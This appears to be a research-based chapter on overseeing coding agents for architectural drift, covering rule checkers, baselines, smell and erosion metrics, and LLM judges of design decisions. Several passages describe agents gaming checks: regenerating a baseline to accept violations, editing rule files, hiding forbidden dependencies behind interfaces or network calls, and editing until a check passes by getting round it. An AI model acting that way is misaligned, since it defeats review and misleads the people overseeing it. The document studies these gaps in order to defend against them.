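**Network calls** hide the component they reach from import checks. If web sends a request to an address such as `http://customers.internal/save`, the code for that call depends on a general request library and a text string. If the shop were split into separate services, it could lose most of its import checks, because every forbidden connection could then be a web address.

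**Shared data** connects components that never call each other. For example, an orders component may write a file every night that an audit component reads every morning. If an agent changes the date format in the file, the audit component fails, even though the dependency graph has no path between the two.

Many well-designed programs use all of these techniques, so none is suspicious in itself. If an agent responds to a failing import check by putting an interface between web and the driver, the check will pass whether the change improved the design or merely hid the violation. A team can write rules against the crudest workarounds, for example by allowing only one component to use reflection or the library for network requests, and then review that component's code more carefully.

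### Rules that architects state and tools don't cover

Architects also state rules that aren't about dependencies. *Ontology-Based Architecture Enforcement* (Schröder, 2020) describes an architecture as prescribing both structural and behavioural rules. Decision 1 is structural, but Decision 2 is behavioural, and the shop could check it properly only after turning it into a structural rule.

Herold, in a dissertation on flexible compliance checking, notes that architectural rules are often implicit and informal, partly because teams lack good ways to write them down. The rules also vary so much that a tool needs a very expressive language to state them, and a realistic check has to cover several programming languages and other kinds of file.

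More expressive languages reduce the gap, but they again require the effort of writing queries. Schröder's approach lets people write rules in a controlled natural language, which looks like English but has a fixed grammar and vocabulary so that a program can interpret each sentence. The architect still has to decide exactly what each rule means. For example, a program can't check "Keep the customers component simple" in any language until someone decides what would count as breaking it.

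*Discovering architectural rules in practice* (Buchgeher and Schröder, 2019) describes conformance checking as a test against predefined rules. Such a test misses changes nobody foresaw, like the duplicate postcode check.

### Baselines

A new rule often fails on its first run because older code already breaks it, as the shop's three audit files do. A baseline stores these existing violations so that the checker reports only new ones. In ArchUnit, a developer wraps the rule in a function called freeze, and the first run with storage enabled writes the current violations to a file. Later runs ignore those violations, fail on any others and, by default, remove an entry once somebody has fixed the code. Dependency-cruiser also uses a file of known violations, which a separate command generates.

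Somebody should review the violations before accepting them. In *On the Benefit of Automated Static Analysis for Small and Medium-Sized Software Enterprises* (2016), Gleirscher, Golubitskiy and colleagues checked five systems of about 100,000 to 560,000 lines against their intended architectures. They discussed every reported violation with the company involved, to remove those it tolerated and to find errors in the architecture model. Generating a baseline file with one command skips this review, so a serious violation can be accepted along with many harmless ones.

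A baseline can hide new violations if its entries are too coarse. If the shop's baseline exempts the old audit writer's whole file, an agent can add a function there that changes customer addresses through the driver, and the check still passes. An entry that names the calling function and the class it uses leaves much less room for new violations. It shouldn't contain a line number, because then adding or removing a line higher up in the file would make the old violation look new. ArchUnit ignores line numbers by default for this reason.

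The second way is that somebody regenerates the file. An agent that gets a failing check can fix the code or rerun the baseline command, which is quicker and makes the checker accept every current violation. The agent may do this without intending to deceive anyone, since updating stored results after a change is normal with some other kinds of test. The patch would then contain the forbidden import and one more line in a long generated file that reviewers tend to skip.

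The remedy is to control who may add entries to the baseline. Anyone, including an agent, can safely remove entries, because that only makes the check stricter. Adding an entry grants an exception to a decision, so a person who knows the decision should approve it. A team can enforce this with a short script that compares the entries before and after a patch. The rule files need the same protection, since an agent could just as easily add shop.web to the exempt packages.

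### What rule checks offer for overseeing agents

A checker doesn't run the program or need a language model, so running it on every change takes little compute. It also gives the same result each time for the same code and rules. If a reviewer and an agent disagree about whether web imports the driver, either can rerun the check to find out. By contrast, two of the LLM judges in Canedo's experiments often scored the same program differently.

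Setting up a checker also takes little time, at least for a few simple rules. Gleirscher and colleagues report that introducing each of their three kinds of analysis, including architecture checking, mostly took less than one person-hour per system. The researchers doing this knew the tools, however, and the companies still had to supply the architecture. Working out what the rules should be takes more effort than setting up the checker.

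A check's result is therefore most useful to a reviewer who knows which decisions have rules. With the ArchUnit test in place, someone reviewing an agent's patch can stop searching for direct uses of the driver and look instead for problems the rule can't cover, such as a new function in storage that accepts any SQL text. If CustomerChanges exists, the reviewer can check that one class for logging. The region in the deployment file still needs its own check or somebody who remembers Decision 3.

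## Measuring drift over time without written rules

Most projects write down few of their decisions, so researchers have also looked for drift without written rules. This requires another standard for the code, which can come from the project's past, general design principles or other projects. The choice of standard determines which changes count as drift.

### Rare dependencies in the version history

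A project's version history holds some evidence of what its developers intended. If they keep removing a certain import from a component, they probably don't want it there, even if nobody wrote a rule. *Mining Architectural Violations from Version History* (Maffort, Valente and colleagues, 2015) presents ArchLint, a tool built on this idea. ArchLint needs a map from code to components, as a reflexion model does, but no list of allowed dependencies. The tool works on the assumption that few classes in a component contain violations and that developers often remove them later.

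ArchLint looks for four patterns:

- **A missing dependency.** Most classes in a component use a certain class but this one doesn't, and developers have often added that dependency to classes that began without it.
- **A module used from the wrong component.** Few classes in a component use the module, others used it and stopped, and a different component is its main user.
- **An unwanted class.** Few classes in a component use a certain class in a certain way (by inheriting from it, say), and others did so and stopped.
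- **A backward dependency.** Two components use each other, but most of the references run in one direction. ArchLint flags the ones that run the other way.

Suppose the shop is written in Java and its web component has 40 classes. Patch A's address form is the only one that uses the database driver. Three other classes used it in the past, until somebody moved that code to storage. The calculation for a module used from the wrong component is then:

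```
Scattering rate = classes in web that use the driver / all classes in web
                = 1 / 40 = 2.5%
Deletion rate   = classes in web that stopped using it / classes that ever did
                = 3 / 4 = 75%
Main user of the driver = storage
```

ArchLint starts with strict thresholds (a scattering rate of at most 5% and a deletion rate of at least 95%), so it doesn't report Patch A at first. It then lowers the deletion threshold in steps of 5 percentage points and reports the patch when the threshold reaches 75%. Whenever enough new warnings accumulate, the system's architect judges them and decides whether to continue with looser thresholds.

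In a real case with almost the same numbers, a class in the layer that saves data in a Brazilian university's information system called a class in the service layer above it. Only 1.2% of the classes in its component did anything similar, and 75% of those that ever had were later changed. The architect confirmed the violation.

Across all four patterns, 62.7% of the warnings for the university's system were real violations. Precision was 53.8% for a second private system and 59.2% for Lucene, an open-source search library whose warnings were checked against an existing reflexion model. Precision also varied greatly between patterns. In the university's system, all 92 warnings about modules used from the wrong component were correct, but only 34.2% of the 325 about unwanted classes were. Maffort and colleagues didn't measure recall for the university's system because that would have required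 inspecting all of it for violations.

One false alarm shows how the method might handle a decision like the shop's Decision 2. In the university's system, classes with sensitive data inherit from a class named AuditInfo, which logs changes to them. Of the classes that represent things like professors and students, 88.5% inherited from AuditInfo, many only after the audit service was added. ArchLint therefore flagged the class that stores the list of Brazilian states for not inheriting from it, although that list hardly ever changes and needs no log. The method had found a common pattern but not the reason for it. Like a "must use" rule for whole classes, the method could also miss Patch B.

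### Whether common still means intended

Maffort and colleagues limit their assumption to systems that aren't going through massive erosion. Coding agents could quickly cause erosion on that scale. Suppose nobody notices Patch A, and agents copy its form in nine more classes in web. Ten of 49 classes now use the driver, so the scattering rate is 20%. The deletion rate has fallen to 3 in 13, or 23%, which is below every deletion threshold used in the university study. The method would therefore treat importing the driver in web as normal.

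The experiments with conflicting examples showed that agents tend to follow existing code when no written rule contradicts it. The other half of the assumption, that developers remove violations, also looks doubtful. Ghimire and Damian found that nearly all dependency rules that were broken on the day they were written stayed broken.

A team could calculate the rates only from commits made before it adopted agents, or only from code that a person had reviewed closely. This would stop agents from changing the standard by repetition, but it would also exclude any legitimate change of direction. New projects don't have that option. The university's system had 7,692 revisions over more than four years, while a shop that agents built last month has almost no removals to learn from.

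### Architectural smells

General design principles don't depend on a project's history. An architectural smell is a recurring structure in the dependency graph that breaks such a principle and tends to make a system harder to change. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, measured four of them:

| Smell | Structure | How it could arise in the shop |
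|---|---|---|
| Cyclic dependency | Packages depend on one another in a circle | Storage calls customers, which already calls storage |
| Unstable dependency | A package depends on a less stable one | Audit calls web |
| Hub-like dependency | A component uses many others, and many others use it | Most components call customers, and customers calls most of them |
| God component | One package has too many responsibilities | Agents put every new feature in customers |

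Stability here is measured by a package's instability, C_e / (C_a + C_e), where C_e is the number of packages it uses and C_a is the number that use it. The score runs from 0, for a package that uses no others, to 1, for a package that no others use. The idea is that much code depends on a package with a low score, so that package shouldn't depend on ones that change freely.

Patch A causes none of the four smells. It makes web depend on the database, which uses nothing else in the shop and so has an instability of 0. By this principle, that is the safest kind of dependency to add.

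According to Ghimire and Damian's summary, *An Empirical Study of Architectural Decay in Open-Source Software* (Le, Link and colleagues, 2018) found that design decisions often drift from the architect's intent and that the resulting smells increase maintenance effort. Earlier studies also found that smells persist and accumulate in ordinary development. If the number of smells rises after a team adopts agents, that is therefore weak evidence that the agents caused the increase, because the number would probably have risen anyway.

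### Smell counts after projects adopt agents

Larsen and Moghaddam used difference-in-differences to separate the effect of agents from this ordinary growth. This method compares the change in projects that adopted agents with the change in similar projects that didn't. If smells grew by 5% in the projects with agents and 4% in the others, about 1 percentage point of the growth would be attributed to the agents.

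The researchers found 74 Java projects on GitHub with visible traces of agents and matched them with 77 projects that had no such traces when selected. They used a tool named Arcan to count the smells in monthly snapshots, from six months before adoption to six months after. Because projects adopted agents at different times, they used data from the comparison projects and from the adopters' own months before adoption to predict how many smells each adopter would have had without agents. They then subtracted this prediction from the actual count.

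The number of smells rose by 1.1%, which is well within chance, while the amount of code rose by 12.8%, so smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading that as an improvement, since the old smells were still there and the projects had just grown. Any team that tracks a measure per line of code risks the same mistake, because agents write a lot of code.

The two groups had moved in parallel before adoption, which supports the comparison. But the 95% interval for the number of smells runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, and a rise of 11% would nearly match the growth in code. The total also consists almost entirely of cycles, with an average of 333 per snapshot against fewer than 10 of each other type, so a real increase in god components might barely change it. Arcan failed most often on the largest projects, which therefore dropped out.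 Six months may also be too short for structural problems to appear.

### Complexity in programs that agents keep extending

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines code inside functions rather than relationships between packages. It gives agents 36 programming problems, each in three to eight stages. At every stage, the agent receives a new specification and has to extend its existing code without seeing the tests or remembering earlier sessions. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text and later requires it to handle five more languages. An agent that scattered Python-specific code throughout the tool in the first stage has to rework it later.

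Their measure of "structural erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions in a function, such as if-statements and loops. Each function gets a mass:

```
mass(f) = complexity(f) × √(lines in f)

erosion = total mass of functions with complexity above 10
          ------------------------------------------------
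                   total mass of all functions
```

Suppose a program has one function of 36 lines with complexity 12, and four functions of 9 lines each with complexity 3. The large function has a mass of 12 × 6 = 72, and the small ones have 3 × 3 = 9 each, or 36 together. Erosion is 72 / 108, or 0.67. If the agent split the large function into two with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion would fall to 0.

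This is not erosion in Perry and Wolf's sense. The specifications prescribed no internal design, so the agents had no architecture to violate.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the runs. In one run, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The model had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. A measure that points a reviewer to such a function is useful regardless of the project's written decisions.

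The same formula gave an average erosion of 0.34 across 473 open-source Python projects, compared with 0.68 in the agents' code. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but the steps aren't equivalent. An agent's step is a whole new specification, while a project's step is the gap between two commits in a sample of up to 30 from its history. The agents' programs were also new and small, and a small command-line tool may well keep more of its logic in one place than a mature library does.

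Prompting agents to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting and similar habits lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the open-source projects. But the share of stages at which the model's program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and in most cases erosion still rose from stage to stage.

The consequences of a high erosion score are less clear. Erosion was almost uncorrelated with whether the agent passed the next stage (-0.02) and only weakly correlated with that stage's cost (0.17). The number of lines of code predicted the cost much better (0.50).

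### The same measure on two architectures

A later study, *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026), applied this formula to two versions of a Java application for a veterinary clinic. Claude Opus 4.8 made the same sixty changes to each. In the Spring version, the agent could keep adding statements to one function. In the version built with the OfficeFloor framework, each new rule was meant to become its own small function. The study's thesis is that OfficeFloor keeps complexity spread out whatever instructions the agent receives. The study's author created OfficeFloor and so had a stake in the comparison.

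By contrast, OfficeFloor's erosion estimates were worse than Spring's under four of the five sets of working conditions, for example 0.126 against 0.087 when the agent received only the change requests. These differences could be due to chance, except when a second agent reviewed each change, where OfficeFloor scored 0.091 and Spring 0.042.

When the author applied the formula only to the class that receives the requests, the ranking reversed, with Spring scoring 0.204 and OfficeFloor 0 under the basic condition. Some of the sixty rules need complicated calculations in either version, such as checking phone numbers. OfficeFloor had more complexity in large functions overall, but none of it was in the class that every request passes through. When applied to the whole program, the formula can't distinguish a long calculation in its own function from a function that has accumulated sixty unrelated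 rules.

The author's interest in OfficeFloor matters here because he chose the narrower measurement, but he also reported results unfavorable to OfficeFloor. A fresh agent that read the finished code recovered slightly more of the rules from the Spring version. Each change to that version also cost $0.15 less and took 48 seconds less. Spreading out the complexity brought no visible benefit, at least over the course of sixty changes.

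### Why the results differ

In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) reached the most pessimistic conclusion about agents' code. They had MetaGPT, a system in which several agents play roles such as architect and engineer, build five applications, each from four increasingly demanding prompts. The number of architectural smells rose with the number of lines of code, with a rank correlation of 0.94. They call this a law that quality declines as volume grows. But a larger program has more places for smells, so it would normally have more of them even if its quality were the same. The study had no human-written applications of similar size for comparison.

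Zhu and colleagues also concluded that more detailed prompts don't help. But the added detail was mostly features, such as coins and a menu for a game, and every version contained the same short request for modular code. They therefore tested only whether describing the product in more detail improves the structure. Describing the architecture helped considerably in the experiments with stated constraints.

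| Study | Code | Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Existing Java projects | Six months after adoption | Number of smells | No clear change |
| Orlanski and colleagues | New Python programs | Three to eight stages | Share of complexity in complex functions | Rose in 77% of runs |
| *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* | Two versions of a Java application | Sixty changes | Same as above | Mostly no clear difference between versions |
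| Zhu and colleagues | New Python applications | One build per prompt | Number of smells | More in larger programs |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the unit of analysis. A function can grow to 240 lines without adding a dependency between packages, so erosion rises while the smell count stays the same. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which has nearly the same design as Larsen and Moghaddam's study, supports this. It found that code complexity rose by 41% after projects adopted the Cursor editor. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complex code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them, but nobody has tested this directly.

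The starting point also matters, because an agent in an established project adds to a structure that people designed, whereas the agents in *SlopCodeBench* built on their own early choices. This may partly explain why the veterinary application still scored around 0.1 after sixty changes, compared with 0.68 in *SlopCodeBench*, although the language and the model also differed. A team that tracks such a score should compare it with the same project's earlier values, not with a published average.

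### Better scores with a broken decision

Larsen and Moghaddam used smells because open-source projects rarely have an intended architecture to compare the code with, and they state that smells don't capture design intent. The shop does have recorded decisions, and its scores can improve while its compliance with those decisions gets worse, or the reverse.

If the small program with an erosion of 0.67 is part of the shop and the agent writes Patch A as two tidy functions with a mass of 9 each, total mass rises from 108 to 126. The large function still accounts for 72, so erosion falls to 0.57. Smells per thousand lines also fall, because the patch adds lines but no smells. Both measures improve even though the patch makes web write directly to the database.

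Conversely, erosion can rise when a developer repairs a violation. Suppose the same program, before Patch A, also has a function that imports customer records from a file. It has 34 lines and a complexity of 10, just within the limit, and it never calls audit. With this function included, erosion is 0.43. A developer then adds two lines that log each record if it has changed. The program now obeys Decision 2, but the function's complexity is 11, so its whole mass counts as eroded and the score rises to 0.79.

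## Language models as judges of recorded decisions

Unlike the smell and complexity scores, an LLM judge takes the prose decision itself as input, along with some code, and returns a verdict on whether the code complies. Nobody has to translate Decision 2 into a pattern of imports first.

### From a decision record to a verdict

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline with five steps:

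1. A model splits each ADR into single decisions. The shop's ADR 2 contains two: every change to a customer record goes into the audit log, and it gets there through the audit component. Code that wrote straight to the log would respect one and break the other.
2. A script reads the status line and keeps only decisions that are in force.
3. A search picks out the code most closely related to the decision, because a large repository doesn't fit into the model's input.
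4. The judge receives the decision, its context and consequences, and the code that the search found. It returns a verdict with a reason.
5. Other models or people check the verdict.

The search in step 3 uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so for each decision the program retrieved the five pieces of code whose lists were closest to the decision's.

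The judge had three verdicts to choose from. "Compliant" meant that the code gave clear evidence of the decision. "Not compliant" meant that the code contradicted the decision or contained no trace of it. "Code is insufficient to answer" was for decisions that code can't settle, for example about costs or working practices. For Patch B, a good answer would look roughly like this:

```
Decision:   Every change to a customer record goes into the audit log.
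Judgement:  Not compliant
Reason:     changeAddress in CustomerRecords saves a new address through
            storage. Neither it nor anything it calls writes to the log.
```

### Results for 305 decisions

Su and colleagues started from the 921 repositories that Buchgeher and colleagues had collected. They kept large, active projects whose ADRs followed a known template, which left 980 ADRs from 109 repositories. Those ADRs contained 1,471 individual decisions, of which 1,317 passed the status filter.

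Marco-o1 judged each decision first, and Mistral Nemo, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 checked its verdict. All four are open models with about 8 to 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards.

Three of the researchers then checked a random sample of 305 decisions by hand. They judged 179 compliant and 65 not compliant, and couldn't tell from the code for the other 61. These counts and those below are calculated from the published rates.

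| Model | Accuracy | Violations caught (of 65) | False alarms (of 240) | Recognised as unanswerable (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | 91% | 57 | 4 | 42 |
| Qwen3 | 90% | 60 | 10 | 41 |
| Mistral Nemo | 85% | 50 | 17 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 83% | 55 | 8 | 56 |

For Marco-o1, the rates also determine which verdicts it confused:

| Researchers' verdict | Marco-o1: compliant | Marco-o1: not compliant | Marco-o1: insufficient |
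|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 179 | 0 | 0 |
| Not compliant | 5 | 57 | 3 |
| Code is insufficient | 15 | 4 | 42 |

Most of its mistakes concerned decisions that the code couldn't settle. All four false alarms involved these decisions, so a team could probably avoid many false alarms by removing such decisions beforehand. The 15 unfounded "compliant" verdicts are more worrying for oversight, because a reviewer who trusts them will stop checking. A judge that received only the shop's source code could make the same mistake with Decision 3.

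### Which decisions the models misjudged

At least one of the four models was wrong in 92 of the 305 cases. The researchers sorted these cases by kind of decision.

| Kind of decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and deployment | 39 | 42% |
| Design principles and intentions | 24 | 26% |
| Interaction between modules | 16 | 17% |
| Several conditions or branches | 9 | 10% |
| Dependent on context, such as behaviour at run time | 4 | 4% |

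They also classified the mistakes by cause. In 45%, the models misread the meaning or logic of the decision, for instance by treating partial compliance as full compliance. Missing context accounted for 28%, gaps in technical knowledge for 18%, and unsupported assumptions for 9%.

The 42% is a share of the errors, so it doesn't measure how often the models get infrastructure decisions wrong. Some of these errors may also come from how the pipeline selected files. Su and colleagues collected files with common programming language extensions, such as .py and .java, so the judge may never have received the deployment files that would show whether a project followed the decision.

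Access to those files probably isn't enough, at least for a small model. *Can an LLM Detect Instances of Microservice Infrastructure Patterns?* (Duarte, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built around GPT-5 nano that reads any kind of text file. The tool looked for nine ways of deploying and connecting services in 190 repositories, and the researchers compared its answers with those of people who work on the projects. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, ranged from 0.09 to 0.70 depending on the pattern. It did better on patterns that leave recognisable files, whereas a storage region is often just one line in a long settings file.

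### Why the accuracy may not carry over

Several features of the test make 91% look better than a team should expect when it checks agents' work.

The search is more likely to return code that follows the decision than code that violates it. A search for code that resembles ADR 2 will tend to find functions that mention the audit log. The new function in Patch B mentions neither auditing nor logging, so it could easily rank below the top five. The published recall doesn't account for this, because the expert who checked the verdicts started from the same input as the models, so a violation in a file that the search didn't return could go uncounted.

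"Not compliant" also covered decisions with no trace in the retrieved code, so some of the 65 cases may be decisions that nobody had implemented yet. That is useful to know about a repository, but a judge of patches should report only contradictions. Otherwise, it could report that a patch changing the colour of a button breaks Decision 2 because the patch contains no trace of audit logging.

The status filter also counted decisions marked "proposed" or "WIP" (work in progress) as accepted, so the judge checked some code against decisions the team may not have made.

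The agreement between models is weak evidence that they were right. Average agreement between pairs of the four models was 83%, but the three validators saw Marco-o1's answer before giving their own. Qwen3 agreed most closely with Marco-o1, which Alibaba built from an earlier Qwen model. The researchers also saw the models' answers and reasons, which may have shifted their own verdicts toward the models'.

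The size of the models is the one feature that probably works the other way, since a stronger model should misread fewer decisions.

### Evidence from stronger models

Ghimire and Damian say that conformance checking with language models is still little studied. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found the task largely absent from research on language models and architecture. No one seems to have repeated the ADR experiment with a leading model.

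The closest substitute is the three-model vote in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, which matched human experts about four times in five. At least two of the three models agreed in 95% of cases, but with three possible verdicts, models answering at random would do so 78% of the time.

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models on a related question, whether an agent's patch correctly fixes an issue. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches for the Django framework that had all passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. Stricter tests and a manual check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at each setting. No combination of model and effort accepted fewer than 45% of the wrong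 patches.

Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable. A later analysis by a language model found that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue didn't ask for the behaviour the stricter test checks. The result is still notable because the researchers' own product, an agent tool called Trust My Bot, relies on this kind of review.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three models judge patches from 35 agent submissions. GPT-6 Sol typically accepted 40% of the patches that failed the tests, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini typically accepted about 66%. GPT-6 Sol also rejected more good patches than the other two models, typically 22%.

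Marco-o1 missed 8 of 65 violations (12%), but it is very unlikely to be a better judge than Claude Opus 5.5. Its task was easier in at least one respect, since a judge with a recorded decision has something specific to look for, while a reviewer of correctness has to consider every way a patch could fail. Shen and colleagues also chose incorrect patches that had passed a set of tests. The shop's patches are in between, because they pass the tests but each one breaks a written decision.

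### How many alarms would be real

In the sample of 305 decisions, 93% of Marco-o1's alarms were correct. More than a fifth of those decisions were violations, though, and violations are much rarer among everyday changes. Let r be the share of violations that a judge catches, f the share of everything else that it flags by mistake, and b the share of changes that contain a violation. The share of alarms that are real is then:

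```
precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

r = 57 / 65  = 0.877
f = 4 / 240  = 0.0167
b = 0.0029

precision = 0.00254 / (0.00254 + 0.01662) = 0.13
```

The value for b is the rate of confirmed violations that Ghimire and Damian found in agent-assisted commits. At that rate, 29 out of 10,000 changes would contain a violation. The judge would flag about 25 of them, along with 166 changes without one, so about 13% of the flagged changes would contain a violation.

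The answer depends heavily on b:

| Share of changes with a violation | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.29% | 13% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 5% | 73% |
| 21% (as in the sample) | 93% |
| 40% | 97% |

The calculation illustrates the effect of rare violations but isn't a forecast. The 0.29% figure is based on only five violations and covers only import rules that a program can check. Agents may break other decisions far more often, since roughly 40% of the patches in Yu and colleagues' benchmark broke a design constraint. The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain because it is based on four cases. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 0.7% and 4.2%, which would put precision at 28% for the lower rate and 6% for the higher.

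The two sets of figures also measure different things, since Marco-o1's rates describe verdicts on one decision and a whole repository, while b describes commits. A team would check each commit against all the project's decisions, and each check could raise a false alarm. At a rate of 1 in 60, a project with 30 decisions would get at least one false alarm on about 40% of its harmless commits, if the errors were independent. Checking only the decisions that a commit could plausibly affect would therefore considerably reduce false alarms.

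### Sentinel, a system in use at a company

Results from the travel and expenses company Navan look much better than 13%. *Sentinel* (Milev and Kanagala, 2026) describes a system that checks code against design documents and ADRs across more than 120 microservices (small programs that together make up a product) and 20 teams. One agent stores a structured summary of every commit. Another periodically groups these summaries into development initiatives and compares each initiative with the recorded decisions.

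Sentinel reported 18 cases of drift, with a "true positive rate" of 83%. That term usually means recall, but here it presumably means the share of reports that were real, since 15 of 18 is 83%. Reports came an average of 12 minutes after the commit, soon enough for whoever gave the agent the task to remember it.

Grouping commits may explain part of the high precision. An initiative of fifty commits is more likely to contain a violation than any single commit, and it gives the judge one chance to raise a false alarm instead of fifty. Sentinel may also report only cases it rates as clear.

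Milev and Kanagala don't give the recall, the number of commits or the length of the trial. Eighteen reports is fewer than one per team. That could mean that Navan's developers rarely depart from their designs, or that Sentinel misses most of the cases where they do.

### What a judge needs for the three patches

A judge can only compare a decision with the material it receives, and each of the shop's patches requires different material.

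| Patch | What the judge needs besides the ADR |
|---|---|
| A | The changed file in web |
| B | The new function, every function it calls, and a way to tell which functions change customer records |
| C | The deployment file, which data the setting affects, and where the region is |

**Patch A** is easy, because the forbidden import is in the patch itself, but the rule-based check already covers it.

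Patch B shows why a check of an agent's work should start from the patch and not from a search. A judge that receives the whole patch is certain to receive the new function. It also needs the functions that the new one calls, since one of them might write the log entry. An existing function such as changeName, which saves and then logs, would give it an example of compliance. With this material, a judge could also notice a function that logs only when support staff make the change, a case that all three versions of the "must use" rule missed.

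For **Patch C**, the judge needs a file that a pipeline limited to source code would leave out. It also needs the region's actual location, because Amazon's eu-west-2 is in London and a model that relied on the name would accept storage outside the EU. If the deployment file takes the region from a variable set elsewhere, the correct verdict is that the material is insufficient. The small models did worst on that verdict, and a team could avoid relying on it by having a script look up the variable's final value first.

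### Errors that the writing and judging models share

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the one that wrote the code, which can happen when both work from the same information. If ADR 2 doesn't define "customer record", the agent may assume that delivery addresses belong to the order rather than to the customer record, and a judge reading the same ADR may assume so too. Using a judge from a different company wouldn't necessarily help, but clarifying the ADR would.

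Shared mistakes can also come from similar training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. When used as judges, models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Results for models that judge prose and preferences are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

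Some models also seem to favour answers from their own model family. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges gave these answers higher scores, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Li found mixed evidence of this preference when models judged web agents.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the most direct test for reviewing. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had apparently written. Two reviews by that model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by a model from another developer together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models.

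Review by the same model can also help. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models shown 89 pieces of their own code with proven security flaws recognised the flaw in 70 (79%), so a model can make a mistake that it would notice if asked to look for it. The benefit depends on how much the model checked while writing. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviewing its own draft helped OpenAI's Codex but not Claude, probably because Claude had already caught most of what a reviewer could find.

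These results concern facts, bugs and security more than architecture. On design, Yu and colleagues found that four models broke 377 different constraints between them. All four broke 35 of these (9%), while some were broken by only one model. This suggests that most weaknesses in design aren't shared by every model, although the models had to follow the constraints while writing code, which is a different task from checking code against them.

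Better coding agents may make judging harder. In Li's study, judges accepted more wrong patches from more capable agents, even for the same issues, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. This may be because a strong agent's mistakes look more like correct code. Li found that the agent's closing message had no detectable effect on the judges. A team that upgrades its coding agent but keeps the old judge should measure the judge's errors again.

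### What a reviewer can do with the verdicts

The strongest reason to use a judge is that it can take the purpose of a decision into account. For example, neither the import check nor the reflexion model catches code in customers that passes database commands to the function in storage that runs any command. ADR 1 gives a judge grounds to flag this because it says the team wants to be able to replace the database, while the one-line rule from AGENTS.md alone would give it little.

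The judge's verdicts still need sorting before people spend much time on them. Even at 13% precision, about one alarm in eight would be real, compared with one in 345 changes picked at random. Running the judge is also cheap. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort cost about 12 cents each, so the main burden is the time people spend reading alarms.

A team can spend less time checking alarms by requiring each one to quote the recorded decision and the line of code that contradicts it. A script can discard any alarm if either quote doesn't exist in its source. Alarms that only report a lack of evidence can go on a separate list.

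Some alarms will be correct but not worth a reviewer's attention. When Li used GPT-6 Sol to judge customer-service agents, the judge rejected 350 conversations in which Claude had completed the task. In nearly a third of these, it cited a policy rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The agent had often broken this rule, but the benchmark didn't count that as a failure. A judge that receives all of a project's ADRs may likewise report breaches of minor conventions alongside more important ones, such as a missing audit entry, unless the team tells it which decisions matter most.

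"Compliant" verdicts need caution too, since nobody reviews the changes that a judge passes. For a decision as important as the audit log, a team could have a person read a random sample of the passed changes that touch customer records. This would also help the team estimate the judge's recall on its own code.

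## Running checks while the agent works

An agent can use a check's results during its task, and a reviewer can use them afterwards. The agent already gets these results from the shop's ArchUnit test whenever it runs that test with the others. It can then fix Patch A before anyone reads it, while the task and relevant files are still in its context.

The drawback is that the agent starts working to satisfy the check. An agent that keeps editing until the report is empty will usually succeed, whether by moving the database code to storage or by finding a way around the rule. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence that the code follows the architecture than it would be if the agent had written the code without seeing the check.

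### How ContextCov turns instructions into checks

Many projects have a context file but no checks for the rules in it. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a tool that generates checks from such a file and runs them while the agent works. It has five steps:

1. **Extract.** A program collects each instruction together with the headings above it, and a language model rewrites it as a rule that makes sense on its own. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests. Without the headings, it might also apply to the code for web pages.
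2. **Route.** A model assigns the rule to one of four kinds of check, for commands, source code, dependencies or judgement.
3. **Generate.** Claude Code writes a short Python program for each rule, tries it on the repository and revises it if the results look like false alarms. For judgement rules, it writes instructions for an LLM judge instead. Developers can read, edit or disable the checks before using them.
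4. **Run.** Command checks run before each command, and the others run on the whole repository or only on the agent's changes.
5. **Return the violation.** The agent receives the rule, the location and usually a suggested repair.

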